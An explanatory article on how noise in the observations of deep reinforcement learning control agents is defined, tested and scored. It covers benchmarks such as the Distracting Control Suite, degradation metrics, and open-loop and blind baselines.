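# How noise in images and state readings degrades deep reinforcement learning agents, and how the damage is measured

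## What does a control agent observe, and what counts as noise?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act by trial and error. The network tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more common. Researchers use the method to control simulated bodies and robot arms, among other things. The resulting controllers often perform very well in the conditions they were trained in, but badly once something disturbs their input, such as small errors in the joint readings or a video playing behind the robot. Measuring this drop in performance takes some care because "noise" covers different kinds of disturbance. Some disturbances destroy information about what the body is doing, while others add irrelevant information but leave the rest intact.

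### The loop, with a walking figure as the example

The agent is the learner, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the environment is in some state s, and the agent receives an observation o and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward r. The agent picks actions using its policy, π(a | o), which gives the probability of each action given the observation. This loop is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

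Most tests of noisy input use the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated continuous-control tasks that DeepMind released in 2018 and built on the physics simulator MuJoCo. The suite is still a standard benchmark, but some of its tasks are now too easy for current agents. *V-Simba* (2026), which studies agents that learn from images, uses 18 of the tasks and leaves out the easy group for this reason.

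In walker-walk, the task used as an example here, a two-legged figure confined to a vertical plane has to walk. An action consists of six numbers between −1 and 1 that drive its joints. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and depends on whether the torso is upright and high enough, and on forward speed. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the return, meaning the total reward in one episode, lies between 0 and 1,000. According to *dm_control* (2020), which documents the suite's software, a perfect 1,000 is usually out of reach, but any return below 800 is certainly sub-optimal. In the large set of walker episodes that Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024) recorded in *DMC-VB*, an expert policy averaged about 958 and random actions about 40, so a walker that scores 40 has learned nothing.

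(The return is what researchers report. During training, agents usually maximise a discounted version, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, with γ slightly below 1, which gives rewards in the near future more weight.)

By default, the walker's controller receives 24 numbers as its observation, which EnvPool's *DeepMind Control Suite* documentation breaks down into 14 for the orientations of the body parts, one for height and nine for velocities. Nearly all tasks in the suite are "strongly observable" with the default readings, meaning that a single observation is enough to work out the state. An agent with this kind of input is a state-based agent.

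A pixel-based agent gets camera images of the same figure. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019) uses colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels, so each frame has 21,168 numbers instead of 24. The frame still contains less of what the controller needs, because a still image does not show how fast a leg is swinging. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) therefore treats walker-walk from 64-by-64 images as a partially observed problem. The usual remedy is to give the agent several consecutive frames at once. Ortiz and colleagues stack three because one frame is not enough to compute velocity.

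An encoder inside the agent turns the observation into a representation. Image encoders compress drastically; the one Ortiz and colleagues use reduces three stacked frames to 64 numbers. In an actor-critic agent, two further networks use the encoder's representation: the actor chooses the action, and the critic estimates the return that will follow from a given action in the current situation. Training moves the critic's estimate towards the reward received plus its estimate for the next step, and moves the actor towards actions the critic rates highly. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compares agents in which these updates also train the encoder.

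Unless the designers add other training objectives, the encoder can learn which inputs matter only from the reward. A walking agent always trained in front of the same blue sky has had no opportunity to learn that the sky is irrelevant.

### Where noise enters

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides one turn of the loop into five parts: the starting state, the observation, the choice of action, the physics, and the reward. Input noise belongs to the observation part, written p(o | s), which is the probability of receiving observation o when the true state is s. For a state-based walker without noise, p(o | s) assigns probability 1 to the 24 correct readings. With noise, the same posture can produce many observations.

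The other parts stay as they were. The simulator computes the walker's next posture from its true posture, and it computes the reward from the truth as well. Noise of this kind can therefore do harm by one route only, through the action that the agent picks. A walker that somehow chose the right torques would score just as well with its sensors in chaos. That separates observation noise from weak motors or a slippery floor, where the body really does end up somewhere else. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark that covers all of these, keeps them apart by design, with one module that disrupts observations, another for actions and a third for the environment. (Its observation module can also falsify the reward that the agent receives, which the tests of noisy input considered here do not do.)

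### Two things called Gaussian noise

Suppose that each of the walker's readings carries a random error:

o = s + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Here s is the vector of true readings, and each entry of ε is drawn anew at every step from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. This is additive noise, which is what an engineer would mean by a noisy sensor. The Control Suite's software has a built-in "corruptor" that alters each reading before the agent receives it. The worked example in *dm_control* uses it to add an error with σ = 0.01 to a creature's joint positions.

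Additive noise destroys information, and a short calculation shows how much. Take a single reading whose true value varies over the gait along a bell curve with standard deviation τ. After the noisy value has arrived, the variance that remains in the best possible guess at the true value is

τ²σ² / (τ² + σ²).

If the noise is half as large as the reading's natural spread (σ = τ/2), about 45% of the original standard deviation remains as uncertainty. At σ = τ the figure is 71%, and at σ = 2τ it is 89%. No encoder can do better from that one reading. Other readings and memory can reduce the uncertainty somewhat, but they can't eliminate it. Other readings help because the parts of a body move together, and memory helps because the laws of motion link each posture to the one before. An agent that acts only on its current readings can't use memory.

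Now suppose that all 24 readings stay correct and the experimenter appends some random numbers:

o = (s, ξ), with ξ drawn from N(μ, σ²I).

Irrelevant input is noise added as extra numbers alongside the exact state readings. In many of their tests, Luo and colleagues append 32 meaningless numbers to their walker's 24 exact readings, for a total of 56 inputs. A controller that ignores the extra numbers has the same input as it would without noise, so it still knows the state exactly, whether σ is 0.2 or 8. The agent must learn which inputs to ignore from reward alone.

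The experimenter can make that learning problem much harder without removing any information. In a variant that Luo and colleagues call random projection, they multiply the combined vector by a fixed random square matrix A, so the agent receives o = A(s, ξ). Because A is invertible, anyone who knew it could apply A⁻¹ and read the state exactly from the first 24 entries, even though each of the 56 inputs mixes true readings with random numbers and looks like the output of a badly corrupted sensor. Since appearance is a poor guide, a disturbance should be classified by whether some function recovers the state from the observation.

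"Gaussian noise in the state" can mean either error added to the readings or random numbers appended to them. Luo and colleagues say their appended numbers simulate "sensor-level randomness", although no sensor reading changes. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) tested both kinds on walker-walk in separate experiments. It also describes the appended dummy variables as "effectively injecting noise into the system", but reports that the agents learned to cope with them. The walker's orientation readings lie between −1 and 1, so an added error with σ = 8 would overwhelm them, while appending 32 numbers with σ = 8 leaves them unchanged. When results are cited without their definitions, readers are almost certain to confuse the two kinds, and two correct graphs of return against "Gaussian noise strength σ" can appear to contradict each other.

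### The exogenous block model

Theorists have a precise model of noise that is harmless in principle. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with an agent that has a camera and follows a path beside a pond in a park. The agent's images show its position on the path, which matters to its task, along with ducks, ripples and changing sunlight, which do not. The ducks move in patterns, but they are not affected by the agent's actions and have no effect on its task.

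The model's full name is the exogenous block Markov decision process, usually shortened to EX-BMDP. Its hidden state has two parts, z = (s, ξ). The relevant or "endogenous" part s responds to the agent's actions. The "exogenous" part ξ evolves by itself:

T(z′ | z, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · T(ξ′ | ξ).

The action a affects only s, and s and ξ do not influence each other. Luo and colleagues state that the reward depends only on s. For the pixel-based walker, Ortiz and colleagues include the joint positions and velocities in s, and the background, camera viewpoint and colour of the figure in ξ.

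The word "block" refers to one more assumption: two different hidden states never produce the same observation. In principle, a perfect encoder can then map any observation to its hidden state. Appended numbers and the random projection satisfy this assumption, but additive Gaussian noise violates it because its errors have no upper limit. Any set of 24 noisy readings from the walker could in principle have come from any posture, so no perfect encoder exists. The block assumption separates the same cases as the two equations above, and it also applies to images.

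The model does not fit the Control Suite exactly. Efroni and colleagues prove their guarantees for a finite number of relevant states and nearly deterministic dynamics, whereas a walker's posture varies continuously. Experimenters use the model's structure without its theorems. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) still uses it this way, applying it to collections of video and treating the endogenous state as the minimum information required for control.

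In other work, "exogenous" has a wider meaning that does not imply "irrelevant". In the earlier model of *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the part of the world that the agent cannot influence may still influence the part that it can. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) notes that the EX-BMDP is stricter because it forbids this. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) studies problems in which uncontrollable factors affect the reward. A gust of wind strong enough to push the walker over would be exogenous in this wider sense, and a controller that learned to ignore it would let the walker fall. Even in the stricter model, applying the label requires judging what is relevant to the task. In driving, Ortiz and colleagues count only the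 scenery as exogenous and treat all other vehicles as endogenous, although the driver does not steer them.

### Sorting the disturbances

Two of the three properties worth knowing about any disturbance are whether it removes information and what it affects: the readings, the background, the whole image or the camera.

Noise also varies in how long it persists. Errors that are independent at each step tend to cancel over several steps, so a controller with memory can average some of them away. A persistent disturbance does not cancel, and its structure can mislead an encoder. Efroni and colleagues give an example in which a network is trained to distinguish real transitions from fake ones. In the park, such a network can use the ducks' movements as a clue, and it ends up with many separate internal states for the same spot on the path.

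| Disturbance | What it disturbs | Over time | Can one recover the relevant state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise added to readings | The true readings | Independent at each step | No, only estimate it |
| Gaussian numbers appended to readings | Nothing; extra inputs sit beside the readings | Independent at each step | Yes, exactly |
| Constant sensor offset | The true readings | Fixed | Yes, if the offset is known |
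| Still image behind the robot | Background | Fixed | Yes |
| Video behind the robot | Background | Persists, frame after frame | Yes |
| Pixel noise behind the robot | Background | Independent in every frame | Yes |
| Pixel noise over the whole image | Robot and background | Independent in every frame | No, only estimate it |
| Shifted or moving camera | The whole view | Fixed, or persists | Usually, while the body stays in view |

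The two rows for pixel noise differ in whether the noise covers the robot. Luo and colleagues fill the background with random pixel values and then lay the robot's own pixels over them, so the robot stays clear. Random values across the whole image would obscure the robot too, although a leg covers many pixels and an encoder could average over them. The "yes" for every type of background assumes that the robot can be told apart from it, which is harder when, for example, a brown leg is in front of a brown wall.

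The effect of a sensor offset, o = s + b with b constant within an episode, depends on whether b changes between episodes and whether the agent trained with it. If b never changes and the agent trained with it, the offset does no harm because the agent learns the shifted values. An agent that trained without it misjudges its posture in the same direction at every step. If b takes a new value in each episode, a single observation no longer determines the state, but a series of them may. For example, velocity readings that indicate steady rotation while the angle reading stays the same reveal an offset in the velocity sensor. Detecting this requires memory, and many of these agents have only a few stacked frames.

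Benchmarks often combine several rows of the table. In the "dynamic" setting of Ortiz and colleagues, a video plays in the background, the camera moves and the figure's colour varies from the original, all at once. Their "static" setting combines a still image, a fixed but random camera position and a new colour. A single return from either setting does not separate the effects of these changes. A disturbance's place in the table also does not determine how much an agent will lose to it, because that depends heavily on whether the agent trained with the disturbance or first meets it in the test.

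## How is a robustness test built and scored?

A walking agent that scores 500 with noisy joint readings may be a good controller that the noise has badly impaired, or a mediocre one that the noise barely affects. To tell which, a reader needs to know the agent's score without noise and how strong the noise was. The training conditions matter even more, because they determine what the test can measure.

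### Clean-trained, same-noise and new-noise tests

In a clean-trained test, the agent trains without noise, and the experimenters then freeze its network and add noise only during the test. The result shows how well the trained agent performs under noise that was absent from its training, as when a robot's sensor wears out after the robot has left the laboratory. Many papers call this zero-shot evaluation, while *Robust Gymnasium* calls it "post-training". *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes it the default for its library of 23 learning algorithms.

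In a same-noise test, the agent faces the same noise distribution in training and testing. Luo and colleagues call this "in-distribution generalization". The term overstates how much the agent must generalize, because although each Gaussian error in the test is a new draw, the agent has trained on millions of draws like it. The test measures whether an agent can learn the task under noise.

A low score in a same-noise test may mean that the noise removed information the task requires, or only that it slowed learning and training ended too early. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, report results after 500,000 environment steps, while Luo and colleagues average ten evaluations made around the two-millionth step. An agent that learns slowly but steadily would look much worse in the first study. Both groups also use settings published earlier for undisturbed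 or mildly disturbed tasks, so some of the drop in score may come from poor tuning.

A new-noise test trains the agent with one set of disturbances and tests it with another. Stone and colleagues use backgrounds from a public collection of short videos, training agents on up to 60 videos and testing them on 30 others. An agent can score well on a same-noise test by memorising the training videos, but a new-noise test requires it to handle backgrounds it hasn't seen. Scores on the two tests can move in opposite directions. As Stone and colleagues added training videos, returns on those videos fell, while returns on unseen videos rose and then levelled off.

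Only clean-trained and new-noise tests measure generalisation. Of the 370 combinations of task and noise that Luo and colleagues tested, only 56 are new-noise tests.

(The remaining combination, training with noise and testing without it, is rarer. Chen and colleagues use it for corrupted rewards, which cannot affect a frozen agent. For sensor noise, it would show whether practice with bad sensors makes an agent worse when the sensors are good.)

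A "clean-trained" agent is one trained in an undisturbed environment, but its network may still have processed disturbed images. Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, train every agent in one fixed scene and test it with random colours or video backgrounds. In one version of their method, however, the software blends each training frame half and half with a photograph from a collection of 1.8 million scenes, and the encoder learns to give the blended frame the same representation as the original. The encoder has therefore processed many other backgrounds before the test. Comparing this agent with one trained without the photographs is a fair comparison of training methods, but for the agent trained with them, the test is closer to a new-noise test. Some algorithms in RobustRLlib raise the same issue because they train against an adversary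 that falsifies their observations.

In all of these tests, the agent stops learning once the noise appears. An agent that does badly with its network frozen could still adapt quickly if it kept learning. Wibowo and colleagues propose a separate score for agents that keep learning, which includes how long they take to recover.

### Return and relative loss

Let R(σ) be an agent's mean return at noise strength σ, so that R(0) is its clean return. The simplest score is R(σ) itself. The relative loss is the share of the clean return that has gone:

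L(σ) = (R(0) − R(σ)) / R(0).

Relative loss is the better measure of what noise does to an agent, but raw return under noise is the better guide to which agent to use. In an invented example, noise cuts agent A's return from 900 to 450 and agent B's from 500 to 400. A loses 50% of its return and B only 20%, so B is much more robust by relative loss. But A still collects 50 points more than B under noise, which makes it the better choice for a robot with bad sensors.

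In published results too, the method that loses a larger share of its return can still score higher. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *RL-ViGen*, tested several image-based methods in a driving simulator, and Wibowo and colleagues later calculated the relative losses. In the hardest weather, DrQ's return fell from about 38 to 23, a loss of 40%. SRM's fell from about 92 to 45, a loss of 51%, but was still almost twice DrQ's. Wibowo and colleagues print the raw scores beside the percentages for this reason. Their percentages are approximate because they estimated the clean returns from published learning curves, averaging the last tenth of training.

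Stone and colleagues use the retained share, R(σ)/R(0), which is one minus the relative loss. This makes it easy to check whether disturbances compound. If a moving camera and a new background reduced performance independently, the share retained under both would equal the product of the shares retained under each. The measured share was below the product in all 16 of their comparisons, which also included colour changes.

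Relative loss assumes that an agent with no skill earns a return of zero, which is wrong for many tasks. An expert walker whose return drops from 958 to 40, the level of random actions, has lost everything it learned, but its relative loss is 96%. An agent that never learned anything scores 40 with or without noise, so its relative loss is zero, which counts as perfect robustness. Where returns can be negative, relative loss can exceed 100%. One agent in the driving simulator went from about 87 to −2.5 on unfamiliar road layouts, a loss of 103%.

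Chen and colleagues deal with the zero point by fixing two reference returns for each task:

S = 100 · (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

For Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, R_min is about −20, the return of random actions, and R_max is about 3,234, the return of an expert. Scaling returns between these two values makes it easier to average results across tasks with different reward scales. However, a score of 100 means different things on different tasks, because R_max can be an expert's return, the clean return of a standard agent, or a physical limit on speed. S also doesn't measure how much performance an agent loses to noise, since an agent that scores 60 under noise may have scored 60 or 100 without it.

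### Curves, areas and half-points

A single noise strength gives a single comparison, and a different strength can reverse it. Suppose the experimenters double the noise for the two invented agents:

| | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A's return | 900 | 450 | 200 |
| Agent B's return | 500 | 400 | 300 |

Plotting each agent's return against noise strength and joining the points gives its degradation curve. The curves cross at about σ = 1.33, so a study that stopped at σ = 1 would find A better under noise, while one that tested only σ = 2 would favor B.

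The area under the curve condenses all the strengths into one number. Dividing by the width of the range turns the area into an average return:

AUC = (1/σ_max) ∫ R(σ) dσ, from σ = 0 to σ_max.

Joining the points with straight lines gives an average return of 500 for A and 400 for B. Dividing each average by the agent's own clean return gives 0.56 for A and 0.80 for B, so the ranking again depends on whether the score is absolute or relative.

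The area also depends on the noise range and the axis scale, which the experimenters choose. Luo and colleagues test σ at 0.2, 1, 2, 4 and 8. On a linear axis from 0 to 8, the interval from 4 to 8 takes up half the width, so the average mostly reflects very strong noise. On a logarithmic axis from 0.2 to 8, the same interval takes up 19%, but the clean return can't be included because a logarithmic axis has no zero. Areas from two studies are comparable only if they use the same range and axis scale.

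Another summary is the half-point, the strength σ½ at which half the clean return is gone:

R(σ½) = R(0) / 2.

Agent A's half-point is 1. Agent B still has 300 of its 500 points at σ = 2, so its half-point is above 2, but the data don't establish where. Stone and colleagues report half-points for their best clean-trained agents on scales from 0 to 1: 0.2 for camera position, 0.6 for colour, and below 0.1 for the weight of a video blended into the usual background. An advantage of half-points is that they have a physical meaning. For instance, a camera setting of 0.2 allows the viewing angles to change by up to 18 degrees. But a half-point doesn't describe the rest of the curve, so an agent whose score declines steadily can have the same half-point as one whose score stays high and then drops suddenly.

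### Averaging over runs, episodes and tasks

Each R(σ) is an average that is affected by chance in both training and testing. Two training runs of the same algorithm with different random seeds can produce very different agents, and starting positions and noise vary between test episodes. Running more episodes gives a more precise score for one trained agent, but estimating how the algorithm usually performs requires more training seeds. Stone and colleagues use five seeds and 100 episodes, and Chen and colleagues use five seeds and 20 episodes. Luo and colleagues use 12 seeds for state-based agents and five for pixel-based agents, which take much more computation. Chen and colleagues also pair their episodes by reusing the same evaluation seed in every condition, which removes some of the random variation from the difference between clean and noisy scores.

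Five seeds are few when training sometimes fails outright. Stone and colleagues report that their SAC+RAD agent averages 762 on walker-walk without distractions, with a standard error of 184. Four runs near 946 and one near 28 would produce these figures. If that is what happened, none of the five agents scored near 762, and a relative loss calculated from that average would mix the effect of noise with the chance of a failed run.

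Error bars also differ between papers, so readers need to check the caption. Hansen and Wang's show the standard deviation between runs, Stone and colleagues report the standard error of the mean, and Yuan and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals, which are calculated so that 95% of them would contain the true mean if the experiment were repeated many times. If five runs have a standard deviation of 100 points, the bar extends 100 points either way when it shows the standard deviation, about 45 when it shows the standard error and about 124 when it shows the confidence interval. Luo and colleagues calculate their intervals across tasks, so the width also reflects how much the tasks differ.

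The overall loss across tasks depends on whether relative losses are computed before or after averaging. Suppose noise cuts the return from 1,000 to 500 on one task and leaves it at 100 on another. The average of the two relative losses is 25%, but the average return falls by 45%, because the high-scoring task has more weight in that average. Chen and colleagues average first over the settings of each disturbance, then over the disturbances in each task, and finally over tasks with equal weight. This prevents a disturbance with eight settings from counting twice as much as one with four.

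Some studies replace the mean with the interquartile mean, which resists outliers by discarding the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averaging the rest. For the five hypothetical walker runs above, it would be 946 instead of 762. But when scores are combined across tasks, it may discard the ones that noise damaged. Imagine eight tasks with clean scores of 950, 940, 800, 700, 600, 500, 200 and 150. Noise reduces the last two to 20 and 10 and leaves the others unchanged. The interquartile mean is 650 before and after, although the agent has lost at least 90% of its return on each of two tasks. The ordinary mean falls from 605 to 565. Luo and colleagues report the mean because they did not want to ignore tasks that were very easy or very hard.

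### The main benchmarks

The benchmarks below differ in all of these respects. The table covers only disturbances of the agent's input, although several of the benchmarks also change the robot's body, motors or surroundings.

| Benchmark | Input disturbance | Test design | Strength scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting Control Suite, by Stone and colleagues | Object colours, camera position, still or video backgrounds | Clean-trained, same-noise and new-noise | 0 to 1 for each type; also the number of videos, up to 60 |
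| DeepMind Control Generalization Benchmark, by Hansen and Wang | Random colours, video backgrounds | Clean-trained | "Easy" and "hard" sets for each type |
| RL-ViGen, by Yuan and colleagues | Colours, lighting, video backgrounds, camera position | Clean-trained | Named levels, defined separately for each simulator |
| *Robust Gymnasium* | Gaussian or uniform noise added to readings; adversarial errors | Clean-trained and same-noise | σ or range of the added error |
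| RobustRLlib, by Chen and colleagues | Gaussian, uniform or adversarial errors in readings; sensor offsets; image changes in one robot task | Clean-trained | Size of the error, absolute or relative to each reading's spread; levels Q1 to Q4 for image changes |

Another input disturbance leaves the readings intact and appends irrelevant numbers to them. The main evidence on it comes from Luo and colleagues, who vary both σ and the number of appended values.

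RobustRLlib, released in October 2026, is the newest and broadest of the five, with 273 test settings. Its main comparison of 20 algorithms uses 220 of them, which change things such as gravity, friction and motor strength but don't add noise to the observations. Chen and colleagues test noisy readings separately, mainly on Hopper, so an algorithm's overall rank is weak evidence of how well it handles them.

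### Why "easy" and "hard" are not units

Each team sets difficulty labels in its own way, so the labels don't provide a common scale for comparing benchmarks. In 2021, Stone and colleagues chose the "easy" and "medium" settings of their combined benchmark by trying out the handful of algorithms they were about to test, so the labels reflect how difficult the settings were for those algorithms. Easy sets camera and colour to 0.1 and uses four background videos, while medium sets them to 0.2 and uses eight.

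In RL-ViGen, a higher level can mean a different kind of disturbance. For the robot-arm tasks, the lowest level changes the appearance of the background, the next adds moving light and a new colour for the arm, and the highest adds a video background. An agent that fails only at the highest level may have a specific problem with moving backgrounds rather than a general weakness under strong disturbance. The middle level is called "Hard" in one passage of the paper and seems to be called "Medium" in another. In the driving simulator, the levels are sets of weather and lighting conditions, with no videos.

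The same numbered severity level can mean different amounts of disturbance in different tasks. In RobustRLlib, Q1 is the mildest level and Q4 the most severe, but Chen and colleagues set the levels separately for each task and disturbance. Reducing the motors to 60% of their normal strength counts as Q4 for Hopper, while reducing them to 40% counts as Q1 for a robot arm that reaches towards a target.

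A standard deviation seems more objective, but it too depends on the reading. An error with σ = 0.1 is trivial for a velocity that normally varies by 10 and ruinous for an angle that varies by 0.1. By the formula for additive noise given earlier, it leaves about 1% of the original uncertainty in the first case and 71% in the second. Chen and colleagues therefore offer a relative version,

σᵢ = c · σ̂ᵢ,

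where σ̂ᵢ is the normal spread of reading i and c is the same for all readings. At c = 0.1, about 10% of the uncertainty remains in every reading, if each is considered by itself. This equalises the loss of information but not necessarily the damage, since a small error in the angle of the torso may topple a walker that could tolerate a larger one elsewhere. Some papers leave even the absolute scale unclear. *Robust Gymnasium* defines σ as a variance in one place and as a standard deviation in another, and a variance of 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.32.

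Measuring the strength of image noise by how much the pixels change can be misleading, because a small change can do more harm than a large one. Chen and colleagues tested a two-armed robot whose controller had learned from demonstrations. The strongest blur changed the images by only 13% but cut performance to a third of its normal level. Changes in brightness altered the same images seven times as much but barely reduced performance.

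## How can we tell a robust agent from one that ignores its input?

An agent whose actions don't depend on its observations earns the same return however noisy those observations are. Its degradation curve is flat, like that of a perfectly robust agent. To tell the two apart, we need to check separately whether the agent uses its input.

### Training on nothing but noise

Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, encountered this problem while trying to make simulated tasks more realistic. They used four MuJoCo bodies from OpenAI Gym: the four-legged Ant, the snake-like Swimmer, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah. Each task mainly rewards moving forward. A camera followed the body, and the software replaced the plain black floor with footage of driving cars. Training and testing used the same pool of 840 videos, so this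 was a same-noise test.

With the videos, returns were close to those with the black floor, with small gaps mainly in HalfCheetah and Hopper. Videos behind Atari games did far more damage. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the MuJoCo agents had stopped using the image altogether rather than learned to filter out the traffic, partly because earlier researchers had obtained similar scores on MuJoCo tasks from images and from joint readings.

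To test whether agents were using their observations, Zhang and colleagues trained new ones on pure Gaussian noise, independent at every step, so that nothing in the input depended on the agent's body. Two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C, still learned policies as good as those they had learned from real images. Zhang and colleagues concluded that current algorithms were solving these tasks "open-loop", without using observations to choose actions. They left the tasks out of their proposed benchmark and recommended the pure-noise test to other researchers.

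The result shows that images added nothing to the returns of these algorithms on these tasks. It doesn't quite prove that the image-trained agents ignored their images, since two policies can reach the same return in different ways. A more direct check would be to freeze an image-trained agent's weights and replace its images with noise. If its return stayed the same, its policy would not need the images.

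### Why a gait can work without observations

A closed-loop policy chooses each action from the current observation. An open-loop controller, as Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2024), in *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, define it, follows a sequence a₀, a₁, …, a_{T−1} that was fixed in advance. In a simulator with deterministic physics,

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t),

the same starting state and the same actions always lead to the same states and the same return. Observations then have no value once someone has found a good sequence. They become useful when something unpredictable happens, such as a push or a different starting posture. Even then, a fixed sequence can work if the system is stable enough for small deviations not to grow. It can't balance an upright pendulum, because the slightest error grows until the pendulum falls.

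Running on level ground is a favourable case because the same movements repeat. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, give each joint i a target angle that follows a wave:

q_i(t) = a_i · sin(θ_i(t) + φ_i) + b_i.

Here a_i is the size of the swing, b_i its centre and φ_i its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θ_i advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, so a leg can swing forward faster than it pushes back. About a dozen numbers describe the whole gait, and a computer can work out every target angle before the episode starts.

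The gait still uses some feedback, though. A simple controller at each joint compares the target angle with the joint's actual angle and velocity, then sets the torque. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment.

The agents that Zhang and colleagues trained on noise had even less information to act on. The network they list has no memory, and the noise was fresh at every step, so an agent could not tell step 10 from step 500. It therefore could not time a gait as the oscillators do, and could only keep drawing its actions from the same distribution, perhaps pushing one joint hard while the others jittered. These agents still matched the ones trained on images, which suggests that the image-trained agents had not learned very much.

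### How far the finding reaches

Later results support that reading. Raffin and colleagues compared their oscillators with agents that received joint readings, including all four of the bodies in the 2018 experiment. SAC, or soft actor-critic, is the algorithm on which many of the agents in noise studies are built. After a million training steps the mean returns, which have no upper limit of 1,000 on these tasks, were:

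| Task | SAC | PPO | Open-loop oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 1,235 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 2,400 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,241 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 356 |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 1,817 | 1,508 |

(The PPO entries for Hopper and Walker2d are identical down to the error bar, so one may be a copying mistake.)

The oscillators earn roughly as much reward as PPO, but SAC earns two to four times as much as the oscillators on every task except Swimmer. So the 2018 finding holds for the level of performance that PPO and A2C reached, but it does not mean that MuJoCo locomotion in general needs no observations.

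Another check is to record an agent's actions and replay them regardless of the environment's state. Eberhard and colleagues did this with SAC on Ant and HalfCheetah, where the starting state varies at random. Any difference between the live and replayed returns must come from that variation, so the difference measures how much the agent gains by reacting to the variation. They also trained a fixed action sequence directly, and it performed comparably to SAC. Their main comparison used episodes of only 100 steps, which gives errors little time to build up, although they report that their method also works over longer episodes.

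Results in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) show that how much an agent can do blindly in the DeepMind Control Suite depends on the task. The agents chose the first 15 actions of an episode normally, then a model that had access only to past actions continued the sequence. The model kept earning reward in cheetah-run and walker-run, where even a general-purpose compression algorithm, which favours repetition, did nearly as well as a trained network. In fish-swim, random actions earned more than the trained network's continuation until the network was given 25 actions to start from.

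An agent may need observations to learn a policy that can later run without them. In *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, Terpin and D'Andrea (2025) trained an agent to rotate a cylinder in a water channel to increase its drag. With measurements of the surrounding flow, the agent raised drag by 25.5%, and replaying its actions without those measurements still raised it by 23.2%. When they withheld the flow measurements during training, none of ten runs learned the task, and drag rose by only 1.8% on average. Rotating the cylinder usually lowers drag at first, which seems to steer an agent without flow data away from the right strategy. An agent that fails the pure-noise test during training may therefore still end up with a policy that could run without observations.

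Conversely, an agent may depend on an input it doesn't need. When Raffin and colleagues added Gaussian noise to a single sensor, SAC's performance fell quickly. Yet a SAC agent trained with noise on that sensor did well, which suggests that the task could be solved without the sensor.

Disturbing an agent's body instead of its sensors is a better way to tell whether it is robust or ignores its input. Random pushes affected the oscillators even though sensor noise didn't, because an open-loop controller can't correct its course. An agent that keeps its return under both kinds of disturbance is much more likely to be using its observations well. Atari researchers faced a similar problem with the Brute, an algorithm that exploits the games' determinism. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) proposes "sticky actions", in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead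 of the new one, so a memorised sequence soon stops matching the state of the game.

### The blind baseline

Stone and colleagues included such a check in the Distracting Control Suite. Their blind baseline keeps the medium settings for colour, camera movement and background, but turns the camera backwards so that nothing relevant to the task is in view. The agent still trains on the reward, so it can learn any behaviour that increases the reward without seeing the body. This makes the baseline harder to beat than random actions, which involve no learning.

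*Mid-Level Visual Representations Improve Generalization and Sample Efficiency for Learning Visuomotor Policies* used the same idea for indoor navigation in 2018, giving the blind agent one fixed image. If a straight corridor leads to the target, the blind agent should do almost as well as one that can see, so a high score there is not evidence of good vision.

On the Control Suite, comparison with a blind baseline shows that agents with high clean scores are not acting open-loop. With moving distractions at the medium setting, the six methods that Stone and colleagues tested averaged between 86 and 103 across six tasks, which they describe as barely better than blind. The blind average must therefore be around 100 or lower. QT-Opt+RAD, an agent that trains on randomly cropped images, averaged 820 without distractions, so it must have been using the camera.

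The same floor makes some flat curves misleading. These are the average returns of two agents with moving distractions:

| Agent | No distractions | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 265 | 98 | 86 |
| QT-Opt+RAD | 820 | 343 | 103 |

Between the easy and medium settings, SAC lost 12% of its return and QT-Opt+RAD lost 70%. SAC's smaller loss is not evidence of robustness, because its return at the easy setting was already close to the blind score and could fall little further. On cartpole-swingup, SAC's return was 384 without distractions, 176 at the easy setting, and 175 at the medium setting.

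Using the blind agent's return, R_blind, as the zero point instead of the return of random actions makes this visible. The share of the useful return that survives is

K(σ) = (R(σ) − R_blind) / (R(0) − R_blind).

Suppose an agent scores 800 without noise, 100 under moderate noise and 90 under strong noise, while a blind agent scores 80. From moderate to strong noise, the return falls by only 10%, but K halves from 2.8% to 1.4% because the agent's gain from its camera drops from 20 points to 10.

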